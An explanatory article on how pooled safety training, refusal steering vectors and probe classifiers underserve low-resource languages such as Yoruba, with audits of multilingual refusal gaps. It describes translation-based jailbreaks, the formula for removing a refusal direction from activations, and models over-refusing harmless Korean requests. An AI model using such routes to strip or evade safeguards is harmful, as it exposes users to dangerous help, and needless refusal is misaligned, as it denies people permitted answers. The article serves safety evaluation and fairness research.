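# Safety interventions fitted to pooled data: how they serve rare languages, dialects and domains

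## Safety training, steering and probes, and what it means to pool data

A large language model is a program that produces text using billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Developers have several ways to keep it from helping with harmful requests. Safety training changes the weights so that the model refuses. Steering keeps the weights fixed and changes the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier that uses those computed numbers to flag harmful requests. All three methods depend on examples, which developers usually pool from many languages, subjects and kinds of conversation, in very unequal amounts. The resulting safeguard can work well on average but badly for people whose language or field supplied few of the examples.

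Some 42 million people in Nigeria, Benin and Togo speak Yoruba. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) translated 400 openly harmful English requests into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin and sent every version to six models. One request in their paper drew a safe reply in English and a harmful one in Yoruba. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, refused 47% of the English requests but only 1% of the Yoruba ones.

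### Safety training

A model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. This stage does not teach it to refuse requests. Developers then usually use supervised fine-tuning. They collect requests paired with good replies, some of them refusals, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make those replies more probable.

After that come preferences. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, a person marks the better one, and the developers use many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which assigns a number $r$ to any reply. They adjust it until

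$$\sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

comes close to the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B. (The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.) The language model then writes many new replies, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. Other methods skip the reward model and adjust the weights directly from the pairs.

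Safety training teaches the model through examples, not through an explicit rule such as "refuse requests for poison in every language". *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) points out that most of the annotators and feedback datasets serve English-speaking settings. The model's behavior in Yoruba is largely a side effect of this training, because the same weights handle both languages. An update computed from English replies also changes the replies in Yoruba, by an amount and in a direction that no one chose.

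### Activations and steering vectors

A model processes text through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers. Activations vary with the text, even though the model's weights stay fixed after training.

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers, as long as an activation, that someone adds to the activations or removes from them to change what the model does. For refusal the usual recipe is a subtraction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, took 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts in a language, ran them through a model, and recorded the activation $x$ at a given layer and at a token position near the end of each prompt. The vector is the average over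 the $n_H$ harmful prompts minus the average over the $n_N$ harmless ones:

$$r = \frac{1}{n_H}\sum_{\text{harmful}} x \;-\; \frac{1}{n_N}\sum_{\text{harmless}} x$$

One harmful prompt may concern explosives and another blackmail. Over enough prompts, these topics average out, leaving whatever the harmful prompts share and the harmless ones lack, which may include more than harmfulness. If the harmful prompts were mostly English and the harmless ones mostly Yoruba, $r$ would point partly from Yoruba toward English.

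Every layer and position yields a candidate vector. Wang and colleagues kept the one whose removal cut refusals most, after discarding candidates that disturbed the model's other output too much. Let $\hat r$ be that vector scaled to length 1. Removing it means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along $\hat r$, which suppresses refusal. Adding a multiple α of it strengthens refusal:

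$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} x) \qquad\qquad x' = x + \alpha\,\hat r$$

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the harmful prompts average (5, 2) while the harmless ones average (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so $\hat r$ is (1, 0). If a new prompt has activation (3, 7), removing $\hat r$ gives (0, 7), and adding it with α = 2 gives (5, 7). In real models, Wang and colleagues removed the vector at all layers but added it at only one.

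This plain kind of steering applies the same change to every input, regardless of its language or whether it is harmful. In context-dependent steering, the direction, the strength, or the decision to intervene depends on the input.

### Probes, thresholds and AUROC

A probe turns an activation into a score. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, used the common logistic form,

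$$p = \sigma(w^{\top}x + b)$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that a prompt is unsafe. To fit it, a developer gathers prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless and searches for the numbers $w$ and $b$ that make the total error small. Each harmful prompt contributes $-\log p$ to that total and each harmless one $-\log(1-p)$, so a confident mistake costs a great deal.

Probes are attractive because they are cheap to run. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They note that the monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra expense is the small classifier, while checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost.

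To turn a score into a decision, the system compares it with a threshold. If the score is higher, the system might block the request or pass it on for a closer check. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimizing a weighted sum of misses and false alarms on separate validation prompts, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic.

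Many studies report AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC can mislead because it ignores the threshold. Suppose harmful English prompts get raw scores of about 8 and harmless ones about 2, and the threshold is 5. In another language the scores might be about 4 and about 1. The AUROC is then 1 in both languages, yet the probe catches every harmful prompt in English and none in the other language. The probe needs calibration for that language, meaning a threshold chosen so that the scores lead to the right decisions there. This may not take much data. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tried it with as few as one harmful and one harmless example per language.

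### Contexts, and why developers pool them

A context is any recognizable kind of input, such as a language, dialect, subject domain or task format. Two varieties of English, for example, can express the same request in different grammar and spelling. Cybersecurity is a difficult domain because a request for help with an attack looks much like a legitimate request for help with defense. For task formats, Kramár and colleagues keep separate error rates for short prompts, long documents and conversations of several turns. The boundaries between contexts are partly a matter of choice. Oppong and colleagues wrote each harmful request in two ways within a single language, once as a literal translation and once as a local speaker might phrase it, and these could count as two contexts or one.

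Pooling means combining examples from several contexts into one set and fitting one intervention to the whole set. A language with 2% of the prompts therefore gets 2% of the weight in the average, and a language with no prompts gets none.

Developers have sensible reasons to do this. Labels cost money, and they exist mainly where earlier projects paid for them. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) notes that most safety data are in English or Chinese. It examined 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty supported many languages, but only five of the developers reported multilingual safety training and adversarial testing. Qualified annotators are also hard to find for some languages. Anyanwu and colleagues had too few to translate their prompts into Yoruba from scratch, so a linguist corrected drafts from Google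 Translate.

Developers also want one model for everyone, and users' messages are not always easy to assign to one language. Speakers of Nigerian Pidgin switch in and out of English within a sentence, and many Arabic speakers type in Arabizi, which is Arabic in Latin letters. If each language had its own intervention, developers would need a rule for handling such messages.

Pooling might help the small contexts. Wang and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models represent different languages in similar ways. If so, English examples could teach a model something it can use in Yoruba. Oppong and colleagues raise the opposite worry, the "curse of multilinguality", in which data from large languages crowd out what is particular to small ones. Both effects are plausible, and the balance between them may well differ between training, steering and probes. An average score over all languages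 will not reveal that balance, so Yong and colleagues want developers to also report worst-group performance, the score in the language where the model does worst.

### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

Researchers commonly classify languages as high-, medium- or low-resource by how much training text is available, but they draw the lines in different places. Aziz and colleagues use a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and call a language high-resource above 1%, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Others use a scale from 0 to 5 that Joshi and colleagues published in 2020. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) lists English at 5, Polish at 4, Thai at 3, Yoruba at 2 and Tajik at 1 on that scale.

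Papers disagree about which languages are high-resource. Aziz and colleagues count Polish as high-resource, while Wang and colleagues include it among their mid- and low-resource languages. The number of speakers is also a poor guide to a language's resource class. Yoruba has about nine times as many native speakers as Belarusian but ranks one class lower. These classes also don't measure safety data, and a language can have plenty of web pages but hardly any labelled refusals.

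### Smaller benefit, no benefit, backfire

Suppose that a model refuses 30% of harmful requests in both English and Yoruba before safety training, and 90% in English afterwards. If the Yoruba figure rises to 50%, Yoruba speakers benefited less than English speakers. If it stays at 30%, they didn't benefit. If it drops to 15%, the training backfired, leaving them worse off than they would have been without it. Someone who tests only the finished model would find a gap in all three cases, but couldn't tell whether training had helped, done nothing or backfired in Yoruba. The 47% and 1% for GPT-4o mini were measured only on the finished model, so they show a gap but not how safety training changed the model's replies in Yoruba.

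A single refusal rate is not enough either, because a model can refuse too few harmful requests or too many harmless ones (over-refusal). Harmful refusal is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and harmless refusal is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. A model that refuses everything has perfect harmful refusal but is useless, so Aziz and colleagues subtract harmless refusal from harmful refusal. Refusing everything then scores 0, the same as refusing nothing. An intervention can improve one rate while worsening the other. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tests both at once in ten African languages, using two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario so that the setting stays constant while the intent varies.

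Some replies are neither refusals nor answers. Writing in Yoruba, Anyanwu and colleagues asked Aya 101, a model that covers 101 languages, for a persuasive argument that Yoruba people are less intelligent than Igbo people. The model printed a Yoruba greeting over and over. Azime and colleagues call this incidental non-assistance. It does no harm, but an innocent request could fail in the same way, and the apparent safety may disappear once a later model handles Yoruba better. Scoring can also make a model look less safe than it is. Faruna detected refusals mainly by searching for English phrases such as "cannot assist", so a refusal in Yoruba could have counted as compliance.

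### What different studies can show

In an audit, researchers send prompts to finished models and score the replies. This shows what users would get, but not what causes any differences. A gap between English and Yoruba, for example, could come from the safety training, a shortage of Yoruba in the original training text, or poor translation. Paired tests narrow down the possible causes by holding the meaning fixed and varying one feature, such as dialect.

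Researchers identify causes through training trials, in which they train copies of one model on different data and compare the results. Because they control how the data differs, they can attribute differences in the results to it, at least for models small enough for them to train. Simulations in which several model-driven agents interact can reveal effects that would not appear in single replies, but only under conditions the researchers invented.

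Measuring activations can help explain the mechanisms behind a model's behavior. Aziz and colleagues point out that when a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba, its activations may contain no usable sign of harm, or they may contain one that fails to trigger a refusal. The reply looks the same either way. A probe can help separate these cases by testing whether the information is present, but its success does not prove that the model uses that information. Steering trials provide some of the missing evidence by changing the activations and checking whether refusals change with them, though they do not show how training produced the pattern. Tests of probes as safeguards have the more practical aim of finding out whether a classifier fitted in one context still sorts prompts correctly in another, at the threshold the developer uses.

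## Theory: when one fit serves every group and when it does not

### Weighting: a 2% share of the average

Fitting a model means choosing its adjustable numbers, θ, to make a loss as small as possible. The loss measures how far the model's outputs are from what the examples call for, and each group counts by its share of the pool:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_g \pi_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\pi_g$ is the fraction of examples from group $g$, and $L_g$ is the average loss on that group. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for cases where $L$ is low but the loss on some small group is high. One of its examples is speech recognition, which works well overall but badly for minority accents.

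As an illustration, let θ be a single number, say how readily a model refuses some type of request. Suppose the best value is 0 for English and 1 for Yoruba, Yoruba supplies 2% of the examples, and the loss is the squared distance from the best value. The algorithm then minimizes

$$L(\theta) = 0.98\,\theta^2 + 0.02\,(\theta-1)^2$$

The slope of this curve, 2θ − 0.04, is zero at θ = 0.02. If the model started at θ = 0.5, both languages began with a loss of 0.25. Fitting lowers the average loss to 0.02 but raises the Yoruba loss to 0.96. Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions would not change the fit, because θ = 0.02 is already the exact optimum. With absolute instead of squared distance, the optimum would be θ = 0, and the Yoruba examples would have no influence on it until they made up half the data.

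Whether training backfires also depends on where the model starts. From θ = −1, the same training cuts the English loss from 1 to almost 0 and the Yoruba loss from 4 to 0.96, because raising θ from there lowers both losses. In a model with billions of weights, the effect depends on whether the two groups' gradients point in similar directions. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a group's loss fastest. The cosine $c$ between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the two gradients are equally long, a small training step lowers the Yoruba loss in proportion to 0.98$c$ + 0.02. The step therefore barely helps Yoruba when $c$ is near 0, and does harm only when $c$ is negative.

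*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes aggregation bias as using one model for groups in which the same input calls for different outputs. If the text shows which group it comes from, as it does with English and Yoruba, and the model is flexible enough, it can learn both answers. The fit that minimizes the average loss then also minimizes the loss for each group. The 2% illustration applies where the fit has little flexibility, as with a single steering vector or a linear probe, or where the input doesn't show which group it comes from. Full safety training is far more flexible, though a short run on few Yoruba examples may not use that flexibility.

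Pooling can also shrink the small group further. Hashimoto and colleagues modelled a service that retrains on its users' data while badly served users leave. In one example, two equally large groups have their optima at −1 and 1, and the model starts at 0, which treats them alike. If each user stays with probability $e^{-\text{loss}}$, 0 is an equilibrium, but any small imbalance between the groups grows. The only other equilibria are −1 and 1, where the model fits one group perfectly.

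An objective that minimized the worst group's loss would give θ = 0.5 in the 2% example, the value the model started with. The training trials cover such objectives.

### Steering: opposed directions, and language inside the vector

A steering vector is an average, so the same arithmetic applies. Let $u_E$ and $u_Y$ be the vectors, each of length 1, that a developer would get from English prompts alone and from Yoruba prompts alone. As an illustration, suppose Yoruba supplies 5% of the pool. The pooled vector is $v = 0.95\,u_E + 0.05\,u_Y$, and its effect along Yoruba's own direction is

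$$v^{\top}u_Y = 0.95\,c + 0.05$$

where $c$ is the cosine between $u_E$ and $u_Y$. At $c$ = 0.5, Yoruba gets about half the push that its own vector would give. At $c$ = 0 it gets 5% of it. The effect turns negative once $c$ falls below −0.05/0.95, or about −0.053, and at $c$ = −0.2 it is −0.14, so a vector meant to strengthen refusal would weaken it in Yoruba.

The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, so fewer than one random pair in a thousand would fall below −0.053. If the two languages' directions were unrelated, the pooled vector would be close to useless in Yoruba but would rarely backfire. Real activations are not spread evenly over all directions, so their cosines can be much larger, whether positive or negative. The calculation also assumes that refusal in Yoruba depends on the component along $u_Y$, which only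 a steering trial can check.

There is some evidence that agreement in direction matters. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built vectors for 36 multiple-choice datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from 2023. Each vector averaged many differences between activations for a matching and a non-matching answer. Steering was more reliable on datasets where those differences pointed the same way. Braun also counted anti-steerable inputs, which the vector moves in the wrong direction. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan and colleagues (2024) had found that in many datasets almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Those datasets were not divided by language, so an average can hide the fact that steering backfires on some inputs, even when nobody had thought of those inputs as a separate group.

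A pooled vector can go wrong in another way, even if harm looks identical in every language. Let $\mu_E$ and $\mu_Y$ be the average activations of harmless prompts in the two languages, and let $h_E$ and $h_Y$ be what harmfulness adds to each. If Yoruba makes up a share $p_H$ of the harmful prompts and $p_N$ of the harmless ones, subtracting the two averages gives

$$r = (1-p_H)\,h_E + p_H\,h_Y + (p_H - p_N)(\mu_Y - \mu_E)$$

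The last term points from one language to the other and has nothing to do with harm. Its size depends on the difference between the two shares.

Suppose activations have only two numbers. The first is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and the second is 0 for English and 4 for Yoruba. Yoruba supplies 5% of the harmful prompts and 25% of the harmless ones. The harmful prompts then average (1, 0.2) and the harmless ones (0, 1), so $r$ = (1, −0.8). Adding $r$ moves every activation toward English. If a developer used $r$ as a probe, a harmful Yoruba prompt would score 1 − 3.2 = −2.2, lower than a harmless English one at 0. Giving Yoruba the same share of both sets, even if only 5%, fixes this.

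The subtraction is reliable enough that people use it deliberately. *No Training Wheels* (2025) compares an image model's activations for groups that share a class but differ in a confounder, such as the background behind a bird, and takes the difference as the direction to remove.

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) measured how much damage an unwanted component of a steering vector can do. Their main test model, Llama 3.2 1B, had to say whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it, and it always answered that it followed. To build the vector, they subtracted the average activation of the model's failures from that of its successes. But every success was an "entailment" item and every failure a "contradiction" item, so the vector mostly captured which label to print. Applying it only to the items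 the model got wrong raised accuracy to 100%, but applying it to items the model had been getting right cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% by producing false contradictions. They suggest balancing successes and failures within each label, which is the same remedy as equal language shares. But balancing may not be enough. Tan and colleagues had split the answer options evenly when they built their vectors, and still found that such surface features often predicted which inputs would respond to steering.

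### Thresholds: good ranking, wrong decisions

The two-number illustration produced Yoruba scores that were in the right order but far too low for a threshold set on English.

As an illustration, suppose a probe's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 0 for harmless English requests and at 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 1.5 catches 93.3% of the harmful requests and raises false alarms on 6.7% of the harmless ones. In Yoruba, both curves sit 1.5 lower:

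| | English | Yoruba, same threshold | Yoruba, threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 93.3% | 50% | 93.3% |
| False alarms | 6.7% | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| AUROC within the language | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |

If 2% of the harmful requests are in Yoruba, the overall detection rate is 92.5%, less than one point below the English rate. The pooled AUROC doesn't reveal the problem either, since it is still 0.981 when 2% of each class is shifted. A downward shift makes the probe less useful, but catching half the harmful Yoruba requests is still better than catching none. With an upward shift of 1.5, the probe would catch nearly every harmful Yoruba request but also flag half of the harmless ones.

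Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, described this problem in classifiers of rude comments, which can give higher scores to any comment that mentions certain identities. They proposed AUROCs computed across groups, including one that compares harmful items from the small group with harmless items from everyone else. In the illustration, this AUROC is 0.856, well below the 0.983 within Yoruba, so it reveals the shift without depending on a particular threshold.

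The gap between the overall rate and the small group's rate follows a simple rule. If the group's share is π, then

$$\text{overall} - \text{small group} = (1-\pi)\,(\text{others} - \text{small group})$$

For the Yoruba illustration, that is 0.98 × 43.3, or about 42.5 points. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) derives this identity for classifiers that return a set of possible labels, with a threshold chosen so that the set contains the right label 90% of the time. The paper tests it on photographs. In one setting, the sets contained the right species for 89% of all bird pictures but for only 51% of waterbirds photographed on land, which made up 2.5% of the pictures used to choose the threshold. Using a separate threshold for each group, with the same model and scores, raised the worst group's figure by up to 34.5 points.

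They also compared five training methods, some designed to help the worst group. The worst group's coverage varied across methods by as much as 35.8 points under a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds. Large groups can also be underserved. On a second set of photographs, the worst-served group held 47.5% of the data, and its shortfall came from the difference in scores.

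Classifiers of malicious prompts show a similar spread. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested such a classifier on datasets left out of its training and found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Compared with each dataset's best threshold, using 0.5 everywhere lowered F1, a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms, by 17 points on one dataset and by less than a point on two others. Shifted scores may not explain all of the spread, since the best threshold for F1 also depends on the share of prompts that are malicious.

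Converting scores to percentiles within each language avoids the need for labelled examples, which choosing a threshold for each language seems to require. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) shows that aligning scores this way preserves the AUROC within each group on average, but changes how requests from different groups rank against one another and can discard real information about risk. Suppose 10% of English requests and 30% of Yoruba requests are harmful. Flagging the top 10% in each language would miss at least two-thirds of the harmful Yoruba requests, however good the probe.

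### Preferences: votes without the voters

So far each group has had a right answer. Preference data add disagreement, often without giving the reward model any information about who disagreed or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects which reply an annotator prefers but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's country, income or instructions. Even when the reward model's input shows the language of a prompt, it may not show what the prompt means to people in a particular place.

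They proved that a reward model trained on such comparisons ranks replies by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another candidate. The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to each reply's score must be zero, and that happens only if

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over candidates } z \text{ of } \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

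The right-hand side goes up whenever $r(y)$ does, so a higher Borda count always means a higher score.

In a hypothetical example, ten annotators compare three replies to a question about a local dispute: a full answer, an answer that leaves out people's names, and a refusal. Six rank them in that order. The other four live where people named in a reply could be attacked, and they rank the answer without names first, the refusal second and the full answer last.

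| Reply | Preferred to the other two by | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 60% and 60% | 0.60 |
| Answer without names | 40% and 100% | 0.70 |
| Refusal | 40% and 0% | 0.20 |

The answer without names wins, although a majority prefers the full answer to it. Borda count favors compromise, which here protects the minority. But the full answer wins when the minority is less than a third of the annotators. With nine annotators against one, for example, the full answer scores 0.90 and the answer without names scores 0.55. A community with 2% of the annotators in pooled data would therefore lose this vote.

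The winner also depends on which replies are compared. If nobody had included a refusal, the full answer would have won 60 to 40, even with six annotators against four. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for the theorem, including how developers sample the replies to compare. The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every reply.

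Real reward models share their weights across all replies. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can therefore rank two replies in the opposite order from every annotator. This could happen across languages. Suppose a reward model has one weight $w$, on whether a reply contains a certain stock phrase. Everyone agrees that the phrase improves replies in English and spoils them in Yoruba, and 98% of the comparisons are in English. Fitting gives $\sigma(w) = 0.98$, so the model gives the correct choice in Yoruba a probability of 2%.

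Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. Suppose, for illustration, that the information annoys each of the 80% who don't need it by 1 unit and benefits each of the other 20% by 10. Including it helps people by 1.2 units on average, yet 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out. That would still be true if the benefit were 1,000. The same paper proves that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the average benefit. Ranking replies by comparisons does match ranking them by average benefit if people's disagreements are independent from one reply to the next and equally spread for each. A safety problem that affects one community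 strongly and others not at all violates that condition.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They used reward models to score pairs of safe and unsafe replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the unsafe reply higher 3.7% of the time, and one trained on the pooled comparisons did so 25.1% of the time. Pooling did improve judgments of helpfulness, on which the pooled model was 68.2% accurate and the harmlessness model was 49.5% accurate, about the same as chance.

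The proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each reply instead of one number. A wide range suggests that annotators were judging by different standards. Ranking replies by the 1st percentile of their estimated scores lowered the rate to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. The method doesn't require a record of which standard each annotator used.

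Methods that adjust the language model directly from preference pairs can have the same problem. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) trained two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B, on pairs that reflected conflicting opinions. As training went on, the margin by which the models favored the chosen reply grew for majority opinions, but for minority opinions it was negative and kept falling.

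A pooled baseline can also disadvantage a minority. Some reinforcement learning methods reward a reply only if it beats the average of its batch, and measure the difference in standard deviations. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) argues that this favors whichever preferences are easiest to satisfy. Suppose replies for one group of users usually earn 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a new reply earns 0.4. That reply is one standard deviation above the group's own average. In a mixed batch with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, it is 1.5 standard deviations below average, so training would discourage an unusually good reply. In the paper, switching to each group's own record modestly raised accuracy at recommending films, from 63.8% to 65.8%.

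### When pooling is the better choice

A separate fit for every group would avoid these conflicts, but small groups have little data, and estimates from little data are noisy. As an illustration, suppose the pooled estimate of some quantity is off by 0.2 for Yoruba, and that single Yoruba examples scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1. The pool is so large that its own noise is negligible. The expected squared errors are

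$$\text{pooled: } 0.2^2 = 0.04 \qquad\qquad \text{Yoruba only: } \frac{1^2}{n}$$

Yoruba's own estimate is better than the pooled one only with more than 25 examples. This break-even point is the squared noise divided by the squared bias, so with a bias of 0.05 it would be 400. For a steering vector, the squared noise and the squared bias are each summed over thousands of coordinates. If all the coordinates are noisy but only a few are biased, the break-even point can be much higher.

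Developers can also combine the pooled estimate with the group's own. With 25 examples from the group, the average of the two has an expected squared error of 0.02, half that of either alone. The best mix gives more weight to the group's own estimate as the group's examples increase, but finding it requires some idea of how biased the pooled estimate is.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, extended this reasoning to whole models. They approximate a group's loss as

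$$L_g \approx \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g^{\,p}} + \frac{\tau_g^2}{n^{\,q}} + \delta_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples from the group, $n$ is the total number, and the other symbols are constants to estimate from data. The first term covers what only the group's own examples can teach, and the second what anyone's examples can. If two groups share every part of a linear model except a constant offset, for instance, only the offset has to come from the group's own data, and it adds an error proportional to 1/$n_g$.

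The dominant term varied by task. When the task was to distinguish things that move through the air from things that move on land, pictures of vehicles barely improved accuracy on animals. For predicting ratings from book reviews, the total number of reviews mattered more than the number from the genre in question. Adding group labels to the inputs could increase the loss on very small groups, probably because they had too few examples for the model to learn separate adjustments for them.

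Rolf and colleagues also found that average loss often changes little over a wide range of data mixes, while the losses of individual groups change a lot. A developer could therefore serve a small group much better with little increase in average loss. Under their formula, even someone who cares only about the average should oversample small groups, because the first examples from a group reduce its loss the most. With $p$ = 1 and equal constants, a group that makes up 2% of users should supply about 12.5% of the training examples.

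### What each mechanism predicts

Any of the mechanisms here could explain a lower refusal rate in Yoruba. They differ in what else we should observe and in which fix should work.

| Mechanism | What to expect | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Small share of the loss | The group's results get worse during training while the average improves, especially if the groups' gradients oppose each other | More weight or more examples for the group, or a model with room for both answers |
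| Opposed steering directions | The pooled vector's effect follows the cosine between it and the group's own vector; near zero it does little, and below zero it backfires | A separate or context-dependent vector |
| Language inside the vector | Steering also moves harmless text toward another language | Equal language shares among harmful and harmless prompts |
| Shared threshold | AUROC within the group stays high, but detection is too low or false alarms are too frequent | A new threshold, with no retraining |
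| Hidden context | The reward model sides with the majority however many comparisons developers add in the same proportions | Recording the context, or estimating a range of scores |
| Too few examples of its own | A separate fit does worse than the pooled one until the group has enough data | Pooling, or a mix of the two estimates |

Several of these can occur at once. If a new threshold restores half of the missing detections in a language, a shift in the scores explains only part of the loss. A low AUROC within the language would indicate that the rest comes from the probe or its input activations, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

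## Audits of model answers across languages

In 2023, two research teams found that GPT-4 and other models of the time gave harmful answers more often in low-resource languages than in English. Developers have since replaced those models several times. Audits of newer models differ on how much of the gap remains, partly because they test different models and use different criteria for a safe answer.

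### The 2023 benchmark on newer models

One of the two teams published its requests as MultiJail, a benchmark in ten languages. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) sent the MultiJail requests to 13 newer models and collected 81,900 replies, or 630 for each model in each language. In the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), 24.5% of replies were unsafe, compared with 22.2% in the high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese).

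Three models account for that small difference. The gap was 17.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.4 for the small Korean model EXAONE 3.5 7.8B, and 8.8 for Mistral Large 3. The average for the other ten was −0.2, which means they were slightly safer in the low-resource languages. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, o4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2 were all within half a point of zero. The paper reports that every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was within one point, but its own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8. It also describes all 13 models as released in 2025 or 2026, although three of the small ones, including Llama 3.1 8B, were released in 2024.

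On MultiJail, the gap has closed for most large models. But the test covers only three low-resource languages. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) classifies over 90% of the world's 7,000 or more languages as low-resource, and these have 1.2 billion speakers in total. MultiJail's translations have also been public for years, so developers may have trained on them.

### English and Korean, with the setting varied separately

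Translating an American benchmark changes its language but keeps its American cities, agencies and laws. To vary language and local details separately, Lee and colleagues assembled 1,235 harmful requests about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive military information, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. Korean translators helped make four versions of the 670 harmful requests that mention particular places or institutions, in English and Korean, each with American or Korean details. In the versions with Korean details, for example, the Anheung Test Site replaces Groom Lake, an American military site. The paper classes Korean as a medium-resource language, so the results are weak evidence about low-resource languages such as Yoruba or Somali.

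Testers had disguised most of the harmful requests and refined the disguises against American models in English. Switching the language to Korean lowered a 0-to-100 harm score by about 10 points on average over 14 models, and switching the setting to Korea lowered it by about 4. The disguises may work less well in translation, so the team reduced every request to one or two plain sentences. The five closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, then complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English. The five open models from international developers complied 6.0 points more often. Of the four models from Korean developers, two complied less often in Korean, by 15.0 and 7.1 points, and two showed almost no difference. Hardly any of the 14 models were close to the overall average, which was 0.9 points lower compliance in Korean.

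Refusals of harmless requests rose too. These are the refusal rates from the main test, in which the harmful requests were still disguised:

| Version | Closed models: harmful | Closed models: harmless | Open models: harmful | Open models: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 7.0% | 23.2% | 4.6% |
| Korean | 65.9% | 11.3% | 26.5% | 5.9% |
| English, Korean setting | 63.7% | 10.9% | 25.4% | 6.7% |
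| Korean, Korean setting | 68.2% | 14.7% | 29.2% | 7.9% |

In Korean, the closed models refused 4.7 points more of the harmful requests and 4.3 points more of the harmless ones. Harmful refusal minus harmless refusal, the measure that Aziz and colleagues use, barely moves: 54.2 in English and 54.6 in Korean. That looks more like a lower threshold for refusing than a better sense of what is harmful, and Korean speakers pay for it when they ask ordinary questions. (The rows with a Korean setting cover only the 670 requests with local details, so part of the rise to 14.7% may come from the different mix of requests.)

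There is also some evidence of a real improvement. When Lee and colleagues left out the refusals and scored only the remaining replies, 12 of the 14 models still gave less harmful content in Korean. But this test again used the disguised requests, so it can't rule out that the disguises became less effective when translated.

There were also many changes in both directions that the averages do not show. Of the 1,048 cases in which a model refused a request in only one language, 711 were refusals in Korean and 336 were refusals in English. Changing the setting of a request had similarly inconsistent effects. Claude Opus 4.5 answered a request about getting an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused when the city was Incheon. Llama 4 Maverick refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States but planned one from China to Korea.

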